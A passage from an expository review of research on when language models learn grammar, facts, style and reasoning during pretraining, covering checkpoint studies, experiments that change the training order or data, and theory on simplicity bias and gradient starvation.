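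Even untrained models scored above chance on the grammar tests, though not on the functional ones. This may be because an untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so it assigns a higher probability to sentences with fewer tokens, and in some pairs the shorter sentence is the correct one. Part of the early score on the grammar tests may therefore reflect token count rather than grammar.

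Four billion tokens is far more than the 100 million words that were nearly enough for RoBERTa. But the small RoBERTa models trained on the same text many times, while Pythia was still seeing new text. A hundred million words may contain enough examples to learn most grammar, but gradient descent needs many more steps to learn it. Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with other models suggested the same for word frequencies.

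*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, by Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, covers a much longer run, the 4 trillion tokens of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model's scores on minimal pairs rose sharply at around 10 billion tokens. The researchers also had it continue openings such as "Alice was" and "Once upon", and scored the results with a second model trained on human judgments of which sentences are acceptable. Those scores jumped between 5 and 13 billion tokens, when the model began to write well-formed prose. The study used only ten checkpoints, each with about two and a half times as many tokens as the one before, so the checkpoints at 5 and 13 billion are probably consecutive and the change could have come anywhere between them.

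By 13 billion tokens, the model had processed about 0.3% of its training text. Its scores on school science, common sense and mathematical word problems rose later and kept improving after the jump in grammar. So for almost all of its training, the model could write grammatical English but had yet to acquire much of its knowledge.

The early date applies to English, which made up most of the training text. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that the same model learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly. This fits the theory that frequency matters, since French grammar is no less regular than English grammar but the model saw far fewer examples of it.

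*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests word forms. After "I love", for example, a model should give "books." a higher probability than "book." (the full stop rules out continuations such as "book clubs"). Pythia models began to improve at this by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, they gave the correct form about 30 times the probability of the wrong one.

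Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models master word forms before meaning, but their evidence about meaning is weaker. They compared the numbers that represent a word at each checkpoint with those in the finished model, and assumed the model had mastered the word's meaning once the numbers stopped changing. The numbers settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3. That was about a third of the way through each run, although Olmo 3's run was about 20 times as long. This suggests that when the numbers settle depends partly on the training schedule, in which adjustments usually become smaller towards the end. A model could also know what a word means while the word's numbers are still changing.

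### From copying to arithmetic

"Functional competence" covers abilities that may develop at very different times. Liu, Sun and colleagues split it up more finely using 91 small tasks, which gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Each task had definite answers that the model had to match exactly. The table shows the rough order in which the models learned the tasks.

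| Type of task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Changing letters | b | B |
| Finding a fact in a passage | John gave 5 apples to Mary. How many apples? | 5 |
| One-step logic | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is it wet? | yes |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

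The order is more complicated than grammar, then facts, then reasoning. The models learned fairly early to answer some questions about content when the prompt contained the information. They could find the number of apples in a sentence before they could reliably recall capitals from training. Simple logic also came before world knowledge, while multi-step arithmetic came after it. Tasks that combine several remembered facts can take longer still, as in Chan and colleagues' comparisons of countries by area.

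The position of logic is uncertain because each of the three basic logic tasks had only twelve questions, with two possible answers. Passing an 80% threshold takes ten right answers, and a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least that many. If it guessed again at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. Requiring a model to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row makes accidental passes much less likely. With that rule, the models' orders still agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79.

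Liu, Sun and colleagues also expected models to learn the parts of a task before the whole. They combined simple tasks into composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. Models learned the composite task no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. All three involved giving a first letter, which may require less than the full skill. For example, a model can give "b" as the first letter of the French for "hello" without being able to spell "bonjour".

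The count of 54 includes ties, and the checkpoints were so far apart that ties were likely. Liu, Sun and colleagues put the spacing at roughly 20 billion tokens, but about 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens, the longest period covered, would be 50 billion apart. At either spacing, grammar that a model learns in its first 4 to 10 billion tokens would appear at the first trained checkpoint, together with everything else it had learned by then. The study is therefore better evidence of the order of later abilities than of how far grammar leads them.

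### How much of the gap comes from the tests

The shared order also depends on what counts as having learned a task. When Liu, Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 50% accuracy, the average correlation between models was 0.86. When they set it at half of each model's own best score, the correlation fell to 0.53, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1.

They think weak models cause the difference. Suppose one model eventually names 10% of capitals correctly and another names 90%. Under the relative rule, the first counts as having learned capitals once it names 5%, and the second only at 45%. The weak model can therefore seem to learn capitals earlier even though it names few correctly.

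Fixed thresholds can also exaggerate how closely models agree on the order in which they learn tasks. The researchers ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. If most models fail the same hard tasks, their orders will correlate even if they learned the other tasks in quite different orders. With relative thresholds, a model reaches its threshold on nearly every task it can do at all, so this source of agreement mostly disappears.

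The choice of threshold matters less to whether form comes before substance within a single model. Liu, Wang and colleagues used relative thresholds for RoBERTa and still found that grammar came first. Their measure slightly favours grammar because it uses a percentage of the best score, and guessing already scores 50% on minimal pairs. A model that rises from 50% to 80% on such pairs reaches 97% of its best score after 92% of its improvement, whereas on a test where guessing scores zero, it reaches that level only after 97%. This bias is too small to explain a difference between a fifth of training and more than half.

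The form of the question probably matters more. A model passes a minimal pair if it gives the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, but to answer an open question it has to give the right word a higher probability than every other word in its vocabulary. The model in the earlier example, which gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.2 as the capital of Australia, gets the open question wrong. If it gave "Perth" 0.02, it would still pass a pair that contrasted Canberra with Perth. A model would therefore appear to learn capitals earlier in training when tested with pairs like this one than with open questions.

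The tests also differ in difficulty. In HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests used in both brain studies, the test-taker picks which of four continuations fits a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano. Its makers designed the questions to be easy for people but hard for the language models of the time. Many grammar pairs, by contrast, test ordinary rules that appear in most sentences. Grammar could therefore seem to be learned early partly because researchers chose easy grammar items and hard common-sense questions.

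Several studies remove one or more of these differences. All six of AlKhamissi and colleagues' functional tests were multiple choice, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. The model did not have to write its own answer, so that requirement cannot explain why these scores rose later than the grammar scores. The questions were still harder in other ways, and some had four options instead of two.

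In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tasks, the model is given one word and has to write another, with no options to choose from. For example, "child" should produce "children", "run" should produce "running" and "Afghanistan" should produce "Kabul". Each task has between 165 and 184 items. Although the tasks share a format and are similar in size, the models generally learned word forms before tasks that depend on stored knowledge. Frequency is the most likely remaining reason for this order.

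Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier put non-linguistic material into minimal pairs. One pair contrasts "36 × 41 = 1476" with the same multiplication given the answer 1486. Another contrasts a correctly nested string of brackets with a copy in which two neighbouring brackets are swapped. The timing for both differed from that for grammar, and the models learned the brackets well before grammar. So tests in the same format can show learning at different points in training. Brackets have form but no meaning, so the early success with them does not mean that the models learned meaning first. The models may only have learned which brackets cannot be neighbours, such as an opening curly bracket followed by a closing round one.

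*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) compares form and meaning most closely, because it tests both on the same four English expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". These expressions follow particular rules of grammar, so one can say "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", but not "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They also convey that the second thing is further along some scale, in this case that the huge rock is harder to lift.

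To test the meaning, Scivetti and colleagues followed the sentence with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same statement with "harder". A model that knows about rocks should prefer "easier" whatever comes before it. The researchers therefore compared two versions of the first sentence, one with "let alone" and one with "or":

preference = loss on the "harder" sentence − loss on the "easier" sentence

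The model passes if this preference is larger after "let alone" than after "or", because the expression must then have added something to what the model had already learned about rocks. The researchers also reversed the rocks, so that the expression implied the tiny one was harder to lift. To pass, a model then had to follow the expression even though it contradicted what the model had learned about rocks.

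The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, mastered the form of these expressions much earlier than their meaning. Both tests compare probabilities, and guessing scores 50% on both. They test the same expressions, so the number of times "let alone" appeared in training cannot explain the difference. Scores on meaning followed similar curves for plausible and implausible implied statements, but ended higher for the plausible ones.

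Even this comparison is not perfectly matched because, as Scivetti and colleagues point out, the grammar test draws on other constructions the model has learned, while the meaning test also requires an understanding of scales such as size and weight. From one checkpoint to the next, improvements in meaning were almost unrelated to improvements in form, but correlated moderately (0.48) with improvements on questions about physical relations between things. The model may therefore have needed knowledge from other sentences before it could learn what "let alone" means.

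The same study contains an exception to the usual order. Pythia's score on COMPS, a test of knowledge about the properties of kinds of things, levelled off about as early as its score on grammar, and before its score on the meaning of the four expressions had risen above chance. Its score on EWoK, a broader test of world knowledge, rose gradually. This difference is hard to explain if all knowledge is learned late. Loose association may be enough to pass many of the pairs in COMPS, since words for animals occur near words for what animals do. Some common knowledge may also appear in text as often as a rule of grammar.

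The tests alone are unlikely to explain the gap between average scores for grammar and knowledge, because the gap appears with relative thresholds, when both are tested with open questions, and when both are tested with two-way choices. The size of the gap is much less certain. No study has matched grammar and facts for format, difficulty and frequency at once, and matching frequency may be impossible without removing the rarity that makes models learn most facts late. Grammar also leads only on average, since models learn some conceptual knowledge as early as basic grammar, and RoBERTa never fully learned the rules for "at least".

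### When models learn style

Presentation includes formality, layout and tone as well as grammar. Researchers have tracked these other features far less often than grammar, probably because few have a single right answer. It is easier to make a minimal pair from "keys are" and "keys is" than from a clear explanation and a dull one.

*Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) provides some evidence about layout. Matsuda and Asahara took OLMo 2 at 24 stages of training and, at each stage, gave it a small amount of extra training in writing a sentence's grammatical analysis as a simple table. By the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps (roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens), the tables reliably included over 90% of the words they should. This was close to when the same model began to write well-formed prose. In many of the 33 languages tested,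 some grammatical relations, including indirect objects, came later and less steadily. The model could therefore fill in the table before it could get all of the contents right. But it had just seen examples of the format, so the result shows how early it could learn a layout when taught, not when it would use one unprompted.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examines changes inside the network during training. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, some features that respond to line breaks were already present after 4 billion tokens and persisted to the end. More abstract grammatical features tended to replace those that respond to particular words or endings, such as "-ists". The line-break features show that the network represented at least one element of layout early, although they may not have helped it lay out text well.

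Another method is to have one judge grade several qualities of the same text, which avoids comparing a grammar test with an unrelated knowledge test. In *TinyStories* (2023), GPT-4 graded stories written by small models trained on simple children's stories. Grammar scores levelled off earlier than scores for creativity and for consistency with the story's beginning. Consistency also required larger models than grammar did. Consistency is closer to substance than grammar is, since a story that changes the dog's owner by mistake has an error in its content. But the stories are invented, so they test little factual knowledge, and the judge may be stricter about one quality than another.

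In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of style and facts. They continued pretraining eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. For each model, they saved 18 checkpoints and averaged each checkpoint's weights with the original model's so that the resulting model could still follow instructions. They tested medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. To measure overall quality, they had another model, GPT-5-mini, choose the better of the adapted and original models' answers to each of 216 medical prompts.

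For each measure, the researchers fitted a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

gain after t tokens = G·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

G is the total gain and τ sets how quickly it arrives, with 90% of the gain reached at t = 2.3τ. The median model reached that point after 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and after 3.5 billion for medical knowledge. A model with both of these values would have made about 67% of its knowledge gain when it reached 90% of its preference gain. This lead of preference over knowledge is much smaller than the lead of grammar over knowledge in pretraining from scratch.

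The judge could have preferred the early checkpoints because their answers were more accurate, so Doll and colleagues also had it score five qualities separately. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training. The researchers class helpfulness as style, although it surely depends partly on content. They also measured, without a judge, how far the models' choice of tokens had moved from that of the original models. This shift reached 90% of its total after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, close to the figure for preference.

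The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only six models had preference and knowledge curves that both flattened clearly enough to compare, and preference flattened first in five of them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The factual scores also depend on GPT-5-mini's medical knowledge, though they followed the multiple-choice results closely. Under grading criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models ended up better than their originals, the same two that had the clearest gains in knowledge.

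All eight models could already write German and answer medical questions before the experiment began, so the result concerns how quickly they learned the style of a new field. A network trained from scratch has to learn the language at the same time, and it encounters many styles at once, from recipes to court judgments. It might still learn medical style before medical facts, since all medical articles share a tone and vocabulary while each fact appears in only a few. But no comparable experiment has tracked both style and factual accuracy from the first step of pretraining.

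## Experiments that change the order of learning

Models usually learn grammar before most facts and reasoning, but this order alone doesn't show why. They may need grammar to learn the rest. Learning grammar may instead compete with learning other things and delay them. Or grammar may come first only because ordinary text contains many more examples of it.

To test whether learning one ability affects learning another, researchers have to change the training, for example by blocking the first ability and seeing what happens to the second. Saved checkpoints are not enough. If every run learns grammar by 5 billion tokens and facts by 50 billion, nobody can tell from the checkpoints how the model would have learned the facts without the grammar.

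*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) shows how observation alone can mislead. The paper studies BERT, a transformer that, like RoBERTa, fills in missing words. When Chen and colleagues prevented BERT from developing attention that follows grammatical links between words, its grammar suffered. Comparing 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds did not reveal this, because the versions whose attention followed these links more closely had neither better grammar nor lower loss.

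### Blocking grammatical attention

In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in particular grammatical relations. When the missing word is "nests", one head may attend mainly to the adjective describing it ("ugly") and another to the verb that takes it as an object ("builds"). This specialisation appeared abruptly in Chen and colleagues' runs, and scores on minimal pairs jumped soon afterwards.

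To control it, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises grammatical attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs, after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The language-understanding tests include judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models had extra training for each test before taking it.

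| Grammatical attention | Loss | Minimal pairs (%) | Language understanding (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74, then 75 | 74, then 74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74, then 77 | 59, then 63 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67, then 62 | 69, then 73 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75, then 76 | 74, then 75 |

The models penalised throughout had worse grammar, so good grammar seems to depend on this kind of attention or on something closely tied to it. But by 300,000 steps they had almost caught up on language understanding, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal about content despite poor grammar. The extra training may have made up for some of what the models lacked, though, and loose word associations may be enough to answer some of the questions. None of the tests measured factual knowledge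 directly.

There are also signs of competition. The penalised models' loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues tested what these models had learned by hiding one word in passages of different lengths. The models improved first on the longest passages and then on shorter and shorter ones, the reverse of the usual progress from single words to longer n-grams. They seem to have relied on related words anywhere in the passage, and less on how near those words were to the hidden one. So a transformer can learn from long contexts before short ones, at least when it is discouraged from using grammatical neighbours.

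The timing explains why brief and permanent penalties had such different effects. A penalty that ended at step 3,000 was over before the alternative strategy took hold. Grammatical attention then formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, perhaps because the models had learned word associations during the delay that helped them later. Ending the penalty at around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was taking hold, gave the worst results on every measure. With a still longer penalty, grammatical attention never rose suddenly, even after the penalty ended.

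The benefit of the brief penalty was small, though, and had disappeared by step 300,000. The models rewarded throughout showed stronger signs of competition, with normal grammar but much worse understanding. Their results show that a model can focus too much on grammar. Ordinary models may not do so, since they are trained without a reward that constantly draws their attention away from other words.

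### Brackets before text

Another approach is to teach a model some structure before it sees any text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets, which contain no facts or English words. In some strings the pairs were nested, as in "([{}])", and in others they could cross, as in "([{])}". To predict a closing bracket, a model must keep track of which brackets are still open, much as it must remember a subject until the verb arrives.

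A model with 160 million parameters did best when it trained on sequences of crossing brackets for 500 steps before training on web text for 10,000 steps. It ended with a lower loss and better grammar than a model trained on text alone. A model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens, including the bracket tokens, to reach the same loss as one trained only on text.

In the control experiments, training first on random strings made the later loss worse, so not just any early training helps. Another 500 steps of ordinary text as the first stage did not improve grammar, so the model learned something from the brackets that it did not learn from the same amount of text. Repeating strings, such as "123123", did not lower the loss at any length of training. Beyond an optimal amount of bracket training, the later loss on text rose again. Hu and colleagues found that attention heads that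 formed during bracket training remained important for grammar afterwards.

### Simple procedures before text

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. Before training on real data, they replaced the numbers that represented each token with random ones, so the models kept no knowledge of particular symbols.

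Models with about 124 million parameters clearly benefited from only 2 to 4 million tokens of this material; 2.1 million tokens was 0.1 to 0.3% of the data that followed. The models then reached the usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of web text, 67% of the program code or 86% of the mathematics problems (for mathematics, after about 10 million tokens of procedures). A model with 1.3 billion parameters benefited less, needing 66% of the web text and 75% of the code.

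In separate tests on two-layer networks, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the procedure, and the benefit vanished. It also mostly vanished when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The gain therefore came from how the weights were arranged rather than from their size. This distinction matters because the size of the starting weights can itself change the order of learning.

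Both form and knowledge improved, but the gains in knowledge were small. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on minimal pairs rose from 73.2 to 75.5%. On multiple-choice tests, its scores rose from 37.3 to 38.2% for school science and from 27.6 to 28.3% for common sense, where guessing would score 25%. The clearest gain in substance was in programming. A small model trained on code solved some short programming problems after the early training, but without that training it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

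### Logic before text

These models saw at most about 10 billion tokens of text or code, so the early training might have given them only a temporary head start. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) continued training to about 100 billion tokens. They first trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.6 billion tokens of logical derivations built from 247 rules, such as inferring "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". The model saw the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach, and had to write the next step. For comparison, they trained one model on text alone and two others that began with similar amounts of brackets or simple procedures.

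| First stage | Final loss on text | Average on 17 small tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.414 | 77.3% |
| Simple procedures | 2.406 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 2.405 | 80.3% |
| Logic | 2.405 | 87.4% |

The logic model reached an average of 80% on the small tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first stage. The tasks, from Liu, Sun and colleagues' set, included plurals, finding a number in a passage, and checking a claim about who arrived first.

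The average gain is less precise than it looks. One of the 17 tasks has a single question, so one answer can move the average by almost 6 points, and two other tasks have only six questions each. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first stage reached 80%, which favours those models. The gains in word forms are more reliable because they rest on 344 questions. The study included only one full run of each kind.

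Logic training changed the speed of learning much more than the order. All four models reached about 80% on minimal pairs within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stopped improving, while their scores on the small tasks kept rising. The order in which the logic model learned those tasks had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the order in the text-only model. The average correlation between ordinary models was 0.81, so starting with logic altered the order about as much as switching to a different model would.

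The 17 tasks do not test recall of facts from training, and Cheng and colleagues did not test question answering or general reasoning in English. Their results therefore do not show whether training on logic leads a model to learn facts earlier. They do show that a model can learn to work with abstract rules before it knows which English words are common, so it does not have to learn word frequency first. But once training on English begins, performance on grammar again levels off early.

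### Sorting the same text

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and change only the order in which the model reads it. This is called curriculum learning, and it usually puts easier text first. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted the Pythia training text three ways: by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of its verbs. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in each order, and compared them with models that read the same passages in random order. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model in two of the four orders.

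To look for stages, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint of their smallest models and fitted a statistical model with five phases. Models trained with each of the four orders went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. These phases describe the weights, so they don't show directly that the models learned skills in the same order.

The effects on grammar were uneven. Sorting by verb variety raised scores by about 9 points on average on one set of minimal pairs, with faulty sentences such as "Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase", but it brought no gain at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. That order put much of the program code first, so the models may have seen too little ordinary English early on. Elgaar and Amiri therefore cannot separate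 the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage, so the direction mattered. Most of the effects shrank in larger models.

Other attempts have had more success, usually under narrower conditions. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that training on easier text first helped with some measures of difficulty, mainly in the early and middle parts of training, and worked well as a first stage before random order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ranked examples by their estimated influence on the model's learning, which beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points with one type of model and 4.6 with another. But the mix of sources hardly changed during training, so the gain did not come from moving from simple kinds of text to complex ones. The paper suggests the gain may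 have more to do with how networks train than with any resemblance to how children learn.

### Changing what the text contains

Changing the mix of data has had larger effects on substance than sorting it. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For some models, worked problems in mathematics, science and programming made up 20% of the data from the start. Straight after pretraining, the best of these models beat the one without such data by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. The advantage lasted through post-training, where it reached 19% on the hardest tests. Giving the other model more worked examples during post-training did not close the gap.

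Models can therefore learn to reason earlier if their data contains more reasoning. But 20% of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, so these models saw reasoning sooner and also saw much more of it in total, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of timing and amount. Akter and colleagues did not track grammar, but models of similar size usually learn most of it within about 10 billion tokens, or 1% of this run, so these models probably still learned grammar before reasoning.

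The mix can also shift in favour of form. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) turned part of the training text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors and putting shuffled sentences back in order. The models had better grammar as early as 5 billion tokens into training, and their final scores on minimal pairs were about 2 points higher.

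How much the exercises lowered test scores depended on how much text was available. When the exercises came from additional documents, a model with a billion parameters did about as well on general tests as one trained only on plain text. When both used the same 42 billion tokens, the plain-text model went through them more than twice, while the other spent much of its training on exercises and scored 4.2 points lower on school science. Yamaguchi and colleagues think it had too little repetition to retain the facts. Each model was trained only once, but the result suggests that grammar and facts can compete for training time even when learning one doesn't interfere with learning the other.

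### Dependence or data

Some of the order arises because one skill depends on another. BERT needed attention that followed grammatical relations, or something like it, to handle grammar well. Zucchet and colleagues' model could not recall a person's birthplace until its attention carried information from the name. Models also seldom learn a combined task before its parts. But these dependences are between particular steps, and none requires a model to master grammar in general before it learns facts. The invented biographies used only a few sentence patterns, so a model could learn them with very little grammar.

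The size of the lead depends more on the data. Adding worked problems made models reason better by the end of pretraining. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, more comparison sentences made models use countries' true areas sooner. Sorting text or starting with logic mostly changed how long each stage lasted.

No experiment has yet made a language model learn most of its facts before its grammar. Changing the mix of ordinary text probably cannot do so, because adding sentences that state facts also adds examples of grammar. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gives a model one example of a particular fact, but it is also one more example of English word order, article placement and subject-verb agreement.

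## Whether finished models still rely on surface cues

A model that starts with a surface cue often learns a better method later, as the larger models in Chan and colleagues' tests did when they began to compare countries by their true areas. But there is a theoretical reason to expect that models never stop using some cues. Training changes a network only in response to its errors, and once a simple cue predicts the answer, few errors remain to make the network learn a harder way to reach it.

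### How an easy cue can stop learning

Suppose a network sorts examples into two classes by giving each a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin m is the size of the score, counted as negative if the score is on the wrong side. The usual loss for such tasks, logistic loss, is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

An example's learning signal is the rate at which its loss would fall if its margin grew:

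signal = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At a margin of 0, the network is guessing and the signal is 0.5. At a margin of 5, it gives the correct class a probability of 99.3% and the signal is about 0.0067, some 75 times weaker. The signal depends only on the total margin, not on which feature produced it. If colour alone has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example barely pushes the network to learn shape, even if the network has not begun to use shape.

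In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, each pattern had its own error, so learning a strong pattern did not reduce the training signal for a weak one. With logistic loss, all the features in an example share one error. Learning the more frequent features reduces that error, which leaves less signal for the rarer ones, so the network learns them more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*.

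Starvation may be more than a long delay, even though the signal never falls quite to zero. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) analysed where training ends in a simplified wide network with logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights. They proved that when two features overlap across examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

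They illustrated this with two crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents interlocked, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard remedies and a different network design all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

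### Simple features that block complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues gave networks several features that each predicted the class perfectly but differed in complexity. One cutoff on the simple feature separated the classes, while a complex feature needed four because the classes alternated in five bands. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the class.

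Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could have learned the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple one and trained again on the same number of examples, accuracy reached 100%. The same thing happened with images that paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, or a one with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

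Ignoring the complex features did not reduce these networks' accuracy as long as the simple one stayed reliable. It did in another experiment, where the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while every complex feature could classify them all. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 5% of the test examples wrong. Yet they classified between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions. The error on those exceptions could have driven further learning, but memorising removed it before the networks learned a complex feature.

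Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data, in which features are easy to define. They give a general definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. Its accuracy was 94.6% overall but 40% for the group it handled worst. They added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins small and so leaves some error that the network can reduce by learning other features. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 83%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. So the network was able to learn hair colour in men, though ordinary training had largely failed to teach it.

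Their other well-known result is weaker evidence. The network had to classify digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore more reliable than shape in training as well as simpler, so the training data supported relying on it.

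### Why text leaves more to learn

Next-token prediction differs from these tasks because surface cues seldom determine which of many thousands of tokens comes next. The training signal that raises the true token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A bigram model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.00003 after "The capital of Australia is" gets a signal of almost 1, the maximum. A model that associates Australia with Canberra and another city, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, still gets a signal of 0.8, so each time the sentence appears, training pushes both models strongly towards learning the fact.

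Memorising exceptions also helps less in pretraining than it did in Shah and colleagues' experiment, because pretraining passes over most text only once or a few times. And networks do stop relying on cues that leave a lot of error. Belrose and colleagues' image networks did so with averages and correlations, and language models partly do so with word frequency.

This reply is weaker when a cue is nearly always right. Suppose a model predicts which of two tokens comes next from a cue alone, and its probabilities match the cue's reliability. Its average loss is 0.67 if the cue is right 60% of the time, but 0.056 if the cue is right 99% of the time. Understanding the content can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.056 in the second case, about a twelfth of the possible reduction in the first.

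The reply is also weaker when only a few tokens depend on content. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which several paths lead out from one starting point. The model is given all the links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step requires planning. After that, the model can copy whichever point follows the last one, without using the goal. Training always supplies the correct earlier steps, so this shortcut predicts every later token perfectly.

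The models learned the shortcut but never learned to choose the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started a model on the wrong path, it followed that path to the end. With five paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 on that step, so in this case a large error did remain. They argue that the later tokens would have helped teach the model to plan, but the model could already predict them using the shortcut. To test this, they hid the correct earlier steps during training, which removes the shortcut. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, though it counts as some evidence for the explanation.

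### Word frequency in finished models

Theory therefore allows for both outcomes, so we need tests of trained models to find out which cues survive. A surviving cue *nudges* an answer if it changes the probabilities but leaves the right answer the most likely. It *overrides* known content if it makes a model get something wrong that the model gets right without the cue.

Whether a surface cue changes a model's answer depends on how strong the competing knowledge is. Suppose a model is choosing between Canberra and Sydney. Its knowledge favours Canberra by 3 units of log-odds, and Sydney's familiarity favours Sydney by 1 unit. The model then gives Canberra a probability of 88%. If its knowledge favours Canberra by only half a unit, the same familiarity leaves Canberra with 38%.

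Word frequency still has at least a small effect on models' predictions at the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues fitted a formula to these predictions, and frequency kept a positive weight even after they accounted for 5-gram probability. The models therefore gave common words more probability than the 5-grams alone would suggest, though the effect was weaker in larger models. Using frequency this way need not be a mistake, because when a five-word sequence has occurred only twice, its count is a poor guide and the word's overall frequency adds useful information.

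A clearer test is a task with one correct answer, where it should not matter how common that answer is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them of this kind. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but 53% when it was an unlikely one. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was likely and 13% when it was not. It counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29 it also answered 30, a much more common number in text.

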